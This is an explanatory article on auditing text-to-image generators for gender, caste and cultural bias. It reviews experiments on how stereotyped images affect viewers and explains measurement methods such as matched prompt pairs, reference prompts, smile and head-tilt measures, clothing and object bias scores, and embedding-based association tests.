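| Strongly stereotyped pictures | 0.18 | – | – |
| Mildly stereotyped pictures | 0.15 | – | – |
| Balanced pictures | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Counter-stereotyped pictures | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not increase implicit bias. People who saw them scored slightly lower on average than people who saw only objects and animals, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Counter-stereotyped pictures halved the bias score in the first study. In the second, the reduction was barely significant compared with people who saw no pictures, and not significant compared with people who saw objects and animals. The effect disappeared in the third study.

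Sim and colleagues suggest that the third study's result may have been distorted because it ran in February 2025, when participants were tired of political news about diversity and AI. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Averaged over the three studies, counter-stereotyped pictures lowered the score by about 0.04 compared with objects and animals, a difference small enough to be chance. The reduction is therefore much less certain than it would seem from the first study alone.

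The pictures also had no significant effect on what people said when asked directly whether men are more brilliant. More frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views, but this correlation can't show whether the pictures influenced them or whether people with such views use generators more.

Other experiments did find that stereotyped pictures changed people's answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 100 participants looked at six faces at a time and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers for a second and a half at a time. Of these pictures, 85% showed white men. Afterwards, this group chose a white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the figure fell slightly,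 from 28.4% to 27.3%.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had 423 Americans search Google. Some looked for pictures of occupations, some looked for written descriptions of them, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Each participant rated the gender they associated with 22 occupations, from −1 for women to 1 for men. Ratings from people who had searched for pictures were on average 0.06 further from 0 than those from either of the other groups. For "model", the average was −0.62 after pictures and −0.32 after text.

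Guilbeault and colleagues also tested participants' implicit association of men with science. The picture group scored higher than the control group both immediately and three days later, but its immediate scores were not significantly higher than the text group's. They call these results suggestive because scores on the implicit test were less stable across their experiments than people's direct answers.

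*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) describes an experiment with four occupations that most Americans don't know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. At the start, the 130 participants tended to assume that men did all four jobs. They then saw pictures of people in each occupation, with nine men for every woman in some occupations and equal numbers in others. After balanced pictures, 58% of their answers named a woman as the more likely member of the occupation, compared with 31% after pictures of mostly men. They were also more likely to choose a woman when hiring for a job they had seen in balanced pictures.

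In a survey experiment whose plan they registered before collecting data, AlDahoul and colleagues found that seeing AI-generated faces from a range of groups reduced viewers' racial and gender bias, while seeing less inclusive sets increased it. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no significant difference. If this result holds more widely, a label such as "made with AI" won't protect viewers from a stereotype.

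### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers and then asked about financial managers. Guilbeault and colleagues asked participants to rate an occupation just after uploading a picture or description of it, so the ratings may partly reflect what was fresh in their minds. Sim and colleagues showed people pictures of physicists and nurses and then tested a much broader association between men and brilliance. A few dozen pictures could change someone's idea of a physicist without changing how strongly they associate men with brilliance.

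Participants also had different amounts to learn from the pictures. Sim and colleagues used familiar occupations that were strongly associated with one gender, and participants already showed a bias without seeing any people. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose obscure jobs so that participants would have few beliefs about them. Even so, sets with nine men to one woman didn't significantly strengthen the initial assumption that the workers were men, while balanced sets reversed it. This looks similar to the first study by Sim and colleagues, where only pictures that contradicted the stereotype had an effect. But in another experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio, with 137 people, mostly male pictures did make participants think of the jobs as more male.

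The amount of exposure may also matter. Sim and colleagues showed only four pictures of each occupation, while Glickman and Sharot showed the same one repeatedly. In real life people see far more pictures over far longer, and hardly any of these experiments measured a lasting effect. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) reports an earlier search experiment in which volunteers estimated how many women worked in a job, then two weeks later saw skewed search results and estimated again. The skewed results accounted for 7% of the second estimates, but the researchers didn't test whether the change lasted either.

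The evidence suggests that skewed pictures of a job have a fairly modest effect on viewers. They can change what people say about who does that job, at least for a short time, but there is much less evidence that they change wider attitudes to women and men.

Nearly all of this research concerns demographic skew. The experiments varied how many women or white men people saw, but not poses, gaze or tools. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* is a partial exception, because it studied how old men and women appear to be in online pictures. In an experiment with 459 people, searching for pictures of occupations strengthened biased beliefs about age and gender and affected whom participants preferred to hire. Apparent age can differ between men and women even when both appear equally often, so depiction bias may influence people too. It is unknown whether pictures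 of a hundred women chefs posing and a hundred men cooking would have any such effect.

### What people want to see

In their third study, Sim and colleagues asked 525 participants to choose how image generators should show women and men at work. The largest group, 44%, wanted the real proportions in each occupation. Another 32.4% wanted equal numbers, and 18.3% said it didn't matter. The counter-stereotyped option was chosen by 4%, and 1.3% wanted exaggerated differences.

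The 4% may understate support for the counter-stereotyped pictures that participants had actually seen, because the option described showing more women than men to help reduce inequality, whereas those pictures showed men as nurses as well as women as physicists. Even so, very few participants supported the only kind of picture that reduced implicit bias in any of the studies. Exposure seemed to change some women's preferences. Most women who had seen only objects and animals preferred real proportions, but women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotyped pictures tended to prefer equal numbers. Men's preferences barely changed.

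Barve and colleagues showed 17 participants images from original and rewritten prompts side by side. In 153 comparisons, participants chose the less stereotyped version 47% of the time and the original 43% of the time, with no clear preference in the rest. But the rewritten prompts changed more than the stereotypes. They often produced groups instead of one person, and more generic settings, so participants who chose the original didn't necessarily prefer the stereotype. Participants often chose the pictures they found more relatable or attractive.

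Developers commonly ask people to compare images and say which they prefer, and Google's model cards report such ratings. These ratings are unlikely to expose a subtle stereotype, because raters may well rate a stereotyped picture higher, as participants in Kay and colleagues' search study did when they judged the male doctor more professional.

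## Choosing prompts and comparison images

An auditor chooses prompts that differ in one respect and compares the resulting images, rather than asking which picture people prefer. The prompts determine which kinds of bias the audit can find.

An underspecified prompt such as "a chef" shows a generator's defaults but is a poor way to look for depiction bias. If 90 of 100 chefs are men, the auditor has only ten women to compare them with. With prompts that name the group, such as "a woman working as a chef" and "a man working as a chef", the auditor can generate as many images of each as needed. Prompts with two people, such as "a chef and a waiter", show who gets which role.

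### Matched pairs and reference prompts

A matched pair is two images whose prompts differ only in the group they name, generated with the same seed where the service allows it. The chef pictures from Chakraborty and colleagues are an example. Both prompts should name a group, because "a chef" alone will sometimes produce a woman. The wording should also sound equally natural for both groups. "Man chef" is an odd phrase that few captions contain, so "a man working as a chef" is safer.

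If matched pairs show women chefs working less often than men, the job may have nothing to do with it. The generator might show women as less active whatever the prompt. A reference prompt leaves out the role and so helps to separate the two explanations. In this invented example, the auditor counts how often people are working in each set of images:

| Prompt | Men working | Women working | Gap |
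|---|---|---|---|
| A man or woman working as a chef | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| A man or woman, no job named | 14% | 12% | 2 points |

The role's contribution is the first gap minus the second:

(70 − 40) − (14 − 12) = 28 points

If the second gap had been 25 points, the role would have added only 5, and the auditor would have found a broad association between women and inactivity. The chef images would be equally biased in both cases. The subtraction only helps the auditor explain where the bias comes from and therefore what a correction should target.

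The example has a weakness that a real audit could share. When the prompt names no job, few of the men or women pictured are working, so the second gap could not have exceeded 14 points. "A man at work" and "a woman at work" would be a stricter reference. The plain reference would be adequate for smiles, since a smile can appear in any picture.

### Services without a usable seed

Images from the same seed resemble each other, so using one seed for both images in a pair removes some of the chance variation from the comparison. It shouldn't change the average gap. If both groups vary equally and the two results in a pair have correlation ρ, sharing seeds multiplies the variance of the estimated gap by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, an auditor who can't fix the seed needs twice as many images for the same precision.

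An auditor can't see the effect of changing a word in the prompt by comparing a single pair of images, because two independently generated images would differ even if their prompts were identical.

Downloadable models generally let auditors control the seed, but some major commercial services don't. OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for its image interface, lists no seed setting for any model from DALL·E 2 to GPT Image 2. For the newer GPT Image 2.5 models, OpenAI's *image generation* guide lists settings for quality, size, format, compression and complexity, but not for a seed. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the starting noise of the open models Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, but for GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 they used seeds only to vary repeated calls. Auditors can test any other service by sending the same prompt and seed twice. If the pictures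 clearly differ, the seed doesn't fix the result.

Commercial services may also change the prompt. A language model often expands or translates the user's request before passing it to the image generator, so two prompts that originally differed by one word may then differ by many. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied this step in DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday things, such as "a living room", then added a country and translated each prompt into a language spoken there, which gave 31 combinations of language and place.

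The rewritten prompts for the United States stayed closest to those that named no country. Prompts for non-Western places changed much more, and the language model added the same narrow, stereotyped vocabulary to prompts on unrelated subjects. Urman and colleagues checked whether these words affected the images by giving original and rewritten English prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts. They concluded that the rewriting caused some of the stereotyping.

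An auditor should therefore save the rewritten prompts wherever possible. OpenAI's basic image interface returns them only for DALL·E 3, but Urman and colleagues also obtained them for GPT Image 1.5, presumably through the interface in which a language model calls the image generator. Without the rewritten prompts, matched pairs still measure what users get, but the auditor can't tell whether the bias arose in the rewriting or the image generation.

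### Two people in one picture

In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) compared pictures of one person with pictures of two. They chose 20 jobs commonly associated with men and 20 with women. DALL·E 3 drew a person in each job alone three times, then drew pairs such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. The 800 paired prompts covered every combination of the two lists, in both orders.

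Crowdworkers labelled each person as masculine or feminine. A person who matched the stereotype for the job scored 1, and one who didn't scored −1. The average, multiplied by 100, is the stereotype score, so 0 means an even split:

| | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs associated with men | −30 | 50 |
| Jobs associated with women | 50 | 45 |
| All jobs | 10 | 47 |

When tested on one person at a time, DALL·E 3 drew men only 35% of the time for jobs such as mechanic and sheriff, which gives a score of −30. In the paired pictures, the figure was 75%. An auditor who used only the single-person test would have concluded that DALL·E 3 slightly overcorrected for these jobs. That test used only 60 images for each list, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a 40-point difference.

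OpenAI's corrections may have worked mainly on portraits of one person. Combining one job from each list in every pair could also have raised the score. If a generator tends to draw one man and one woman whenever it draws two people, even a weak association could determine who gets which job. The paired prompts would then show the direction of the association but exaggerate its strength. Adding pairs of jobs from the same list, such as a mechanic and a carpenter, would help test this.

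Wan and Chang also paired senior and junior roles in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an assistant. The stereotype score was 5 for prompts with one person and 19 for prompts with two. When they added a reminder that anyone could hold either role regardless of gender, the two-person score fell to −11, a modest bias in the opposite direction.

### Requests for and against a stereotype

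Dai and colleagues used three prompts for each scene. "A mover helping with relocation" is neutral and shows the generator's default, while the other two ask for a man mover and a woman mover. Comparing the three shows whether a generator follows a prompt that matches a stereotype more reliably than one that contradicts it. Qwen-Image drew a man for the neutral prompt and still drew a man in every image they sampled for "a woman mover".

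Their benchmark contains 1,831 such triplets. The stereotypes come from two collections of sentences that people wrote to test language models, and most reflect views common in the United States. A language model turned the stereotypes into 4,705 candidate scenes. Dai and colleagues kept a scene if at least one of two vision-language models rated Qwen-Image's neutral pictures as more similar to its pictures of the stereotype than to its pictures of the opposite.

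In the resulting set, Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52% of neutral images and the opposite in 5%. The scenes were chosen because they caused problems, so these rates don't apply to ordinary prompts. The rates also depend on the annotator. GPT-5.4 answered "neither" much more often for the same images, so it found the stereotype in 37% and the opposite in 3.5%.

Dai and colleagues then grouped the triplets by how many of the three neutral images showed the stereotype:

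| Neutral images showing the stereotype | Success of requests for it | Success of requests against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 81% | about 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |
| All triplets together | 72% | 48% |

The gap in the "all three" row is 43 points, but part of it is almost automatic. If Qwen-Image already draws men as movers, a request for a man succeeds even if the word "man" has no effect. The success rate for requests against the stereotype is more informative, and it didn't fall as the default grew stronger. However, the results of failed requests changed. With no stereotyped default, only 2.8% of all requests against the stereotype produced it anyway, and most failures showed neither attribute. When all three neutral images were stereotyped, 31% of requests against the stereotype produced it. On Stable Diffusion 3, this share rose from 4%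 to 48%.

Generators that follow prompts more closely don't necessarily stereotype less by default. On a stereotyping scale from 0 to 5, GPT Image 2 scored 3.49 on the neutral prompts, slightly above Qwen-Image's 3.39, although 99.6% of its images matched the prompt. Nano Banana 2 scored 3.16, but it returned no image for 21% of the requests.

Stereotypes about disability, nationality, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status are also hard to test this way, because the annotators usually couldn't tell which attribute a neutral picture showed. A low rate of stereotypes in those categories is therefore not evidence of fairness.

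Dai and colleagues also tried two methods to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults. In the first, they had a vision-language model rewrite the neutral prompts. In the second, called embedding steering, they changed the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator, known as its embedding. They subtracted the embedding of a stereotyped text from that of its opposite, doubled the difference, and added the result to the neutral prompt's embedding.

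Each method received a score out of 100. Only images that still matched the prompt received credit, and less stereotyped images received more. Unmodified Qwen-Image scored 27.4. When the methods had the exact stereotype for each prompt, rewriting added 8.6 points and the best form of steering added 9.5. When software had to look up the closest stereotype in the collection, it found the right one 40% of the time, and the gains fell to 2.9 points for rewriting and 1.8 for steering. Rewriting with no information about the stereotype slightly lowered the score.

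Even the larger gains are uncertain. Qwen3-VL both wrote the new prompts and scored the images. When another model, InternVL3, rescored a sample, the images still scored as less stereotyped, but no method significantly improved the combined score. InternVL3's scores matched human ratings less closely than Qwen3-VL's did, so its result isn't conclusive either.

### Photographs, storyboards and comics

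Changing an image's format can alter the result even when the scene stays the same. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Each prompt described two people without specifying who did what. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi with an app, and one of them struggles. Six models generated every scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic.

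The researchers labelled a picture biased if it matched the stereotype (the grandfather struggles), counter-biased if it showed the reverse, and neutral if it didn't settle the question. They report that the proprietary models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, produced biased pictures in 25.9% of photographs. The rate was 9.6 points higher in storyboards and 18.2 points higher in comics. Simple averages of their published results for the four models give slightly different figures, but they also show what happened to the other pictures:

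| | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share, leaving out neutral pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26% | 11% | 62% | 70% |
| Storyboards | 37% | 25% | 38% | 59% |
| Comics | 44% | 37% | 18% | 54% |

Much of the increase in stereotyped pictures with comics and storyboards may occur because a comic usually has to show who struggled. This makes pictures that match the stereotype and pictures that reverse it both more common. Park and colleagues conclude that these formats amplify stereotypes and are a stronger test for them, but in the averages, the share matching the stereotype fell among pictures that showed who struggled. A generator that assigned the roles at random, and always made the result clear, would produce 50% biased comics.

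Comics can still reveal associations that a photograph can't easily show. In one scene, an optometrist and a truck driver agree to help with a church event, but one of them is no help. When that was the truck driver, the pictures showed confusion or incompetence, whereas the optometrist was just too busy. Park and colleagues give this as an example and don't count how often it happened. To test it properly, an auditor would need to specify in the prompt which character fails to help, then compare the reasons shown in the pictures.

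The other two models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, which anyone can download, produced neutral pictures 93.6% of the time, mostly because they followed prompts poorly. They often failed to draw the people or events that would have shown who did what, and for Korean prompts they sometimes produced unrelated pictures of food. An auditor who only counted biased pictures would rank them as the fairest of the six, so pictures that don't follow the prompt need their own category. The high neutral rate doesn't apply to open models in general, since Qwen-Image followed prompts well enough to show strong stereotyped defaults.

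### Associations from combined words

Testing a job and an object separately can miss an association that appears only when a prompt contains both. Suppose a generator draws 50% women for "a person" and also for "a person wearing a green hat". It draws 60% women for "an assistant", but 85% for "an assistant wearing a green hat". From the separate results, we would expect 60%, so the combination adds 25 percentage points. Measuring this requires all four prompts and uses the same calculation as for the chefs.

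These numbers are invented, but Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, found similar effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their measure of gender imbalance is 0 for an even split and approaches 1 as the images become all one gender. Adding a scarf raised it for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while adding a briefcase lowered it for secretaries. Green hats raised it for several office jobs but not for farmers or guards, so the effect didn't come from the hat alone.

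Among the five jobs with detailed results, the additions increased imbalance for some and reduced it for others. Imbalance rose from 0.26 to 0.35 for assistants but fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses. The overall average was 0.69 with or without the additions. Combined prompts are therefore not more biased in general, but an auditor who looked only at the average would miss the changes for individual jobs.

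Li and colleagues also tested three existing debiasing methods. FairQueue nearly balanced men and women in the combined prompts, but its pictures matched the prompts poorly, and many lacked recognisable signs of the job. The other two left large imbalances and did little better on simple prompts. The researchers' own method balanced gender about as well as FairQueue, and its pictures matched the prompts better.

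Even successful corrections left other associations in place. Assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors among grass and trees, perhaps because pink hats are rare in photographs of offices, and people with briefcases tended to wear suits. Whether these links matter depends on the audit. If a pink hat makes both a woman and an outdoor setting more likely, the auditor needs to compare the settings of women and men who wear the same clothing.

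### Names and languages

A prompt can signal identity without stating it. In India, many surnames suggest a family's caste, a hereditary social rank. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) used surnames to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in *Beyond Categories of Caste*. They chose 16 names: some typical of upper castes, some typical of lower castes, some with surnames common to both, and some with no surname. Gemini generated images of each person alone and every possible pair together, in six areas of daily life such as eating, studying and worship, for a total of 1,536 images.

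Prompts that didn't mention caste still produced stereotyped associations, which an audit using only explicit labels would have missed. A woman with an upper-caste name smiled on a clean street in a picture of her neighbourhood, while a person with a lower-caste name held a broom on a dirty street. In some pictures of two people praying, the person with the upper-caste name led the prayer while the other sat to one side. People without surnames often appeared doing manual work, and Hindu gods appeared in the background of pictures that had nothing to do with religion.

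The study shows that such pictures occur, but not how often. Singh and colleagues interpreted the images closely instead of counting cues, and Gemini drew each combination of name and prompt only once. Names also suggest region, religion and gender besides caste. An auditor measuring the effect of caste would need many names from each group, matched as closely as possible on these other signals, and repeated images for each name.

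A test that uses only English words for groups would miss much of this, and prompts in other languages may give different results from English ones. In the storyboard and comic study, the proprietary models' rate of biased pictures was on average 7.2 points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones. For photographs from Nano Banana 2, the rate rose from 17% to 35%. The difference may come partly from the setting, because the Korean scenes weren't always exact translations. In the taxi scene, for example, Walmart became the Korean chain E-mart and Uber became Kakao Taxi.

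A cleaner comparison keeps the content the same. *SoS* (2026) describes a test that used short, uniform prompts about 171 cultures. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into 13 languages, and seven models generated images for every prompt from the same seed. The prompts match closely, but an auditor would need to repeat the test with more seeds to check that the results don't depend on that one.

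Even an exact translation may not reach the image generator unchanged. Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the user wrote in. With those services, comparing Korean and English prompts partly means comparing two English texts that the user didn't write.

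## Measuring cues chosen in advance

The simplest way for an auditor to decide what to look for is to list the cues before generating any images. The cues usually come from social science, which has long studied smiles and tilted heads in advertisements, or from stereotypes that earlier audits found. Choosing them in advance also keeps the auditor from searching through hundreds of details until one happens to differ between women and men.

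Each cue then needs a rule that turns it into a number. Some cues suit a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person is wearing a tie, and the auditor compares the share of yes answers. Others vary by degree, so software can measure the angle of a head or the curve of a mouth. A poor rule can hide a real difference, as nearly happened with smiles in one of the audits below.

### Smiles and tilted heads

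In *Smiling Women Pitching Down*, an early large audit of this kind, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined 15,300 DALL·E 2 images of people in 153 occupations, an average of 100 for each. They looked at who appeared, who smiled and whose head pitched downward. Pitch is the up-or-down tilt of the head, which software can estimate from the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose and chin.

In DALL·E 2's images, a larger share of women than men were smiling, and a larger share had lowered heads. Both differences were larger in occupations dominated by women. Compared with 2021 census figures, DALL·E 2 also showed too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. Sun and colleagues found that the gender imbalances and the differences in smiling and head position were all larger in DALL·E 2's images than in Google Images results. This suggests that the generator exaggerated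 patterns already common online, although search results are only a rough substitute for its training images.

As Chakraborty and colleagues point out, this audit read gender from the finished images instead of naming it in the prompts, which can confuse how often women and men appear in each job with how they are portrayed. Suppose a generator draws 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 mechanics, 90 of them men. If 80% of the nurses and 30% of the mechanics smile, regardless of gender, then 75% of the women smile but only 35% of the men. That 40-point gap comes entirely from the mix of jobs. Sun and colleagues found that the gap they measured was larger in some kinds of occupation than in others, so the mix of jobs probably doesn't explain all of it. Naming the gender in the prompts avoids the problem.

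In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) used such prompts with DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1. They generated 384 images from the prompt "color portrait photograph of a man" and 384 from the same prompt with "woman", in two rounds four weeks apart in spring 2025. They registered their hypotheses and methods before the analysis.

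The researchers had planned to count how many people smiled. But everyone in the DALL·E images smiled, as did 97.3% of the people in the Stable Diffusion images, while only 0.8% of those in the Midjourney images did. A yes-or-no count would have missed almost any difference between women and men, so they measured how strongly people smiled. They drew a triangle between the two corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, then averaged the angles at the two corners. A broader smile gives larger angles. A frown could too, but they measured only people already coded as smiling.

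Women's smiles averaged 16.6 degrees and men's 14.0. This is a large gap, about 0.8 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread among images of the same gender. The original method would have shown almost no difference. The researchers chose the new measure after seeing the images, so the result is slightly weaker evidence than a planned test would give, but the measure itself came from an earlier study of yearbook photographs.

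The measure of face-ism was the share of the image that the face filled. The average was 13% for men and 10% for women, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. Women also tilted their heads further to the side, by an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for men, a gap of 0.35 standard deviations. Hand measurements of 30 images agreed closely with the software's.

These averages combine generators that differed widely. DALL·E had the largest gaps in both face size and head tilt. Stable Diffusion showed only a small difference in tilt and none in face size, perhaps because the word "portrait" in the prompt always produced a close-up. Midjourney made men's faces larger but tilted women's and men's heads about equally.

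Demographic skew followed a different pattern from face-ism. Stable Diffusion showed no face-ism, yet all 64 people it generated for the prompt "a competent person" were men. For the same prompt, 42% of the people generated by Midjourney, which did show face-ism, were women.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe this study as confirming the pattern found in DALL·E 2. The study does confirm the finding about smiles, but Weinmann and colleagues measured sideways head tilt, not pitch, so they didn't test the finding about lowered heads.

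Smiles have remained a fairly reliable cue. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that in 602 images from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, 72.9% of the women were smiling but only 29.5% of the men. Counting smiles worked well here, probably because the images showed people at work, where smiling is less automatic than in a portrait. But the study inferred gender from the images, so differences in the jobs shown for women and men may explain some of the gap.

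### Clothing

In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) chose 15 items of clothing, including boots, jeans, dresses, suits, ties and hats. They took candidates from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and kept those that were common, visible and plausible in many situations. Their prompts paired "a woman" or "a man" with one of 16 activities, such as sitting at a table or riding a horse, and they made five images per prompt with each of three generators.

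For every image, three crowdworkers answered questions such as "Do you see a person in a dress?", and the majority decided. The score is the average gap between women and men over all the items:

GEP = (|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of items, and each *v* is the share of images of women that contain an item minus the share of images of men that do. The vertical bars remove the sign, so dresses on women and suits on men don't cancel out. If 30% of the women and none of the men wear a dress, 2% of the women and 17% of the men wear a suit, and 10% of each wear a hat, the score is (0.30 + 0.15 + 0) / 3 = 0.15.

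Zhang and colleagues ran the test with prompts that left clothing open and again with prompts that named an item, such as "a man in boots standing on a skateboard". The last column of the table is an automatic score for how well the images matched the prompts when clothing was left open:

| | Score, clothing left open | Score, clothing named | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 23.5 |
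| DALL·E 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 26.3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.07 | 0.14 | 26.5 |

CogView2 was the weakest of the three generators, but it seemed the fairest when the prompt left clothing open, because it drew too little recognisable clothing to show much difference between genders. Crowdworkers found each item in only 6% of its images on average, compared with at least 9% for the other two. At that rate, its score couldn't have exceeded 0.12 even if every item had appeared on only one gender. When the prompts named the items to draw, its score was the worst of the three.

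The results for individual items are more informative than the total. All three generators failed to generate men in dresses, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion had trouble generating women in ties. Jeans appeared more often on women in DALL·E 2's images and more often on men in Stable Diffusion's, so an auditor who assumed that jeans were a masculine cue would have misread DALL·E 2's images.

Human labels are expensive. For each generator, the study's design required 160 images with 15 questions each and 2,400 images with one question each. With three crowdworkers per question, that makes 14,400 answers per generator.

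Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper substitute using CLIP, which turns text and images into embeddings, with matching ones close together. For each item, they trained a small classifier on 96 sentences, half of which mentioned the item, and then applied it to images. The classifiers put the six scores in the same order as the crowdworkers did. But they were less reliable for single items, especially when the gap was small, so they are better for ranking generators than for deciding whether a generator has a problem with a particular item, such as boots.

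The three generators are now old. Later research is far broader, but much of it addresses a different question. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gave five generators 3,217 prompts about activities, objects and settings without specifying gender, and analysed almost 2.3 million of the resulting images. Women appeared more in scenes of care and men more in technical or physical work. This shows whom a generator draws with a given object or activity, whereas Zhang and colleagues fixed the person and looked at what changed.

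### Objects and layout

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, used a much longer list that covered anything an object detector could label. They took about 73,000 sentences, mostly captions of real photographs, and wrote each in three versions. The versions differed only in whether they said "person", "woman" or "man", or in whether an occupation had "female", "male" or neither before it. Three early versions of Stable Diffusion each generated all three images from the same seed, which gave a matched pair plus a neutral image.

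Software then listed the objects in each image. With equal numbers of images for women and men, the bias score for an object is

bias score = *C*(man) / [*C*(man) + *C*(woman)]

where *C* is the number of times the object appears in images from that kind of prompt. A score of 0.5 means it appears equally often for both, 1 means only for men, and 0 only for women. In one collection of captions, "child" scored 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2.0, so 31% of the children came from prompts about men and 69% from prompts about women. Salad scored 0.22 and "family" 0.11, while "baseball team" scored 0.91. In some of the collections, the software also listed smiles and flowers more often for women.

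The score shows direction but not how common an object is. In that collection, Wu and colleagues kept any object that appeared at least 20 times for one kind of prompt. Each kind had about 16,500 images, so an object could score 1 by appearing in roughly one of every 800 images for men and none for women. An auditor should also report the counts, since a rare object with an extreme score may matter much less than a common one with a score of 0.4.

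The most useful finding is that objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for women and men in most of the collections, but the rates differed significantly for objects the generator added to complete the scene. Wu and colleagues therefore advise users to name more of the objects they want. A request for "a woman working as a chef, chopping onions with a large knife" leaves the generator less to fill in than "a woman working as a chef". Naming objects helps with a single picture but can't change what the generator adds by default.

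They also compared whole images. Images from neutral prompts resembled the images of men more than the images of women, both in the objects present and in the arrangement of light, dark and edges. The differences were small. In the same collection of captions, the objects in Stable Diffusion 2.0's neutral images had an average similarity of 0.476 to those in the images of men and 0.445 to those in the images of women. But the direction was the same for all three versions and all five collections of sentences. If "person" usually produced a man, the neutral images would resemble the images of men for that reason alone, so this comparison is weaker evidence of depiction bias than the direct one between women and men.

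Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) extended the analysis in *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* but tested the same three versions. For newer models, the best evidence comes from Chakraborty and colleagues, who measured posture, gaze, framing, activity and objects together. On their scale, where 0 means a generator depicts women and men the same way, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 0.42 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.61, so better image quality evidently didn't remove this kind of bias.

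### Association tests

An auditor can also compare images without naming any visible cue. Computer scientists had already adapted psychology's implicit association test by replacing people's reaction times with the similarity between word embeddings. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to generated images.

To test whether a generator links careers with men and family with women, they first generated images of "a person" focusing on a career and of "a person" focusing on family. They then generated versions that named a man or a woman. For each neutral image *x*, the association is

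*a*(*x*) = average similarity to the men's images − average similarity to the women's images

The images of men and women show the same subject as the neutral one, so a career image is compared only with other career images. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two images' CLIP embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. If a career image has an average similarity of 0.80 to the images of men and 0.77 to the images of women, its association is the difference, 0.03.

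The effect size compares the two subjects:

*d* = (*m*(career) − *m*(family)) / *s*

Here *m*(career) is the average association of the neutral career images, *m*(family) is the average for the neutral family images, and *s* is the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of associations within each set. A positive *d* means that career images lean more towards men than family images do. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

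Here is an invented example with three images of each subject:

| | Associations | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Family | −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The effect size is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.02 = 1, which counts as large, but the result could easily be chance. There are 20 ways to divide these six images into a first and second group of three, and ten of them produce a gap at least this big in either direction. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues shuffled their images between the two subjects 1,000 times and checked how often a larger gap appeared.

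They ran eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Here *p* is the share of shuffles that gave a larger gap, so a small value means that chance is an unlikely explanation:

| Comparison | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.49 | below 0.001 |
| Straight people more pleasant than gay people | 1.11 | 0.003 |
| Careers more male than family | 0.64 | below 0.001 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 0.32 | 0.27 |
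| Science more male than arts | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Light skin more pleasant than dark skin | −1.24 | 0.019 |

The skin tone test showed a large effect in the opposite direction to the usual stereotype. Stable Diffusion may draw dark-skinned people more pleasantly, or words such as "unpleasant" may have changed the lighting or colours of the comparison images in a way that CLIP treated as similar to light skin. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

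Embedding similarity can reveal a resemblance between two sets of images even when there are no clear faces to classify and nobody has thought of the relevant cue, but it doesn't identify what the images share. A career image may be close to the images of men because it contains a man, a suit, an office or a certain kind of framing. Because the neutral prompts leave gender open, the test also mixes demographic skew with depiction bias. In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, nearly all the neutral images for science and careers depict boys, a skew that people could have found by counting.

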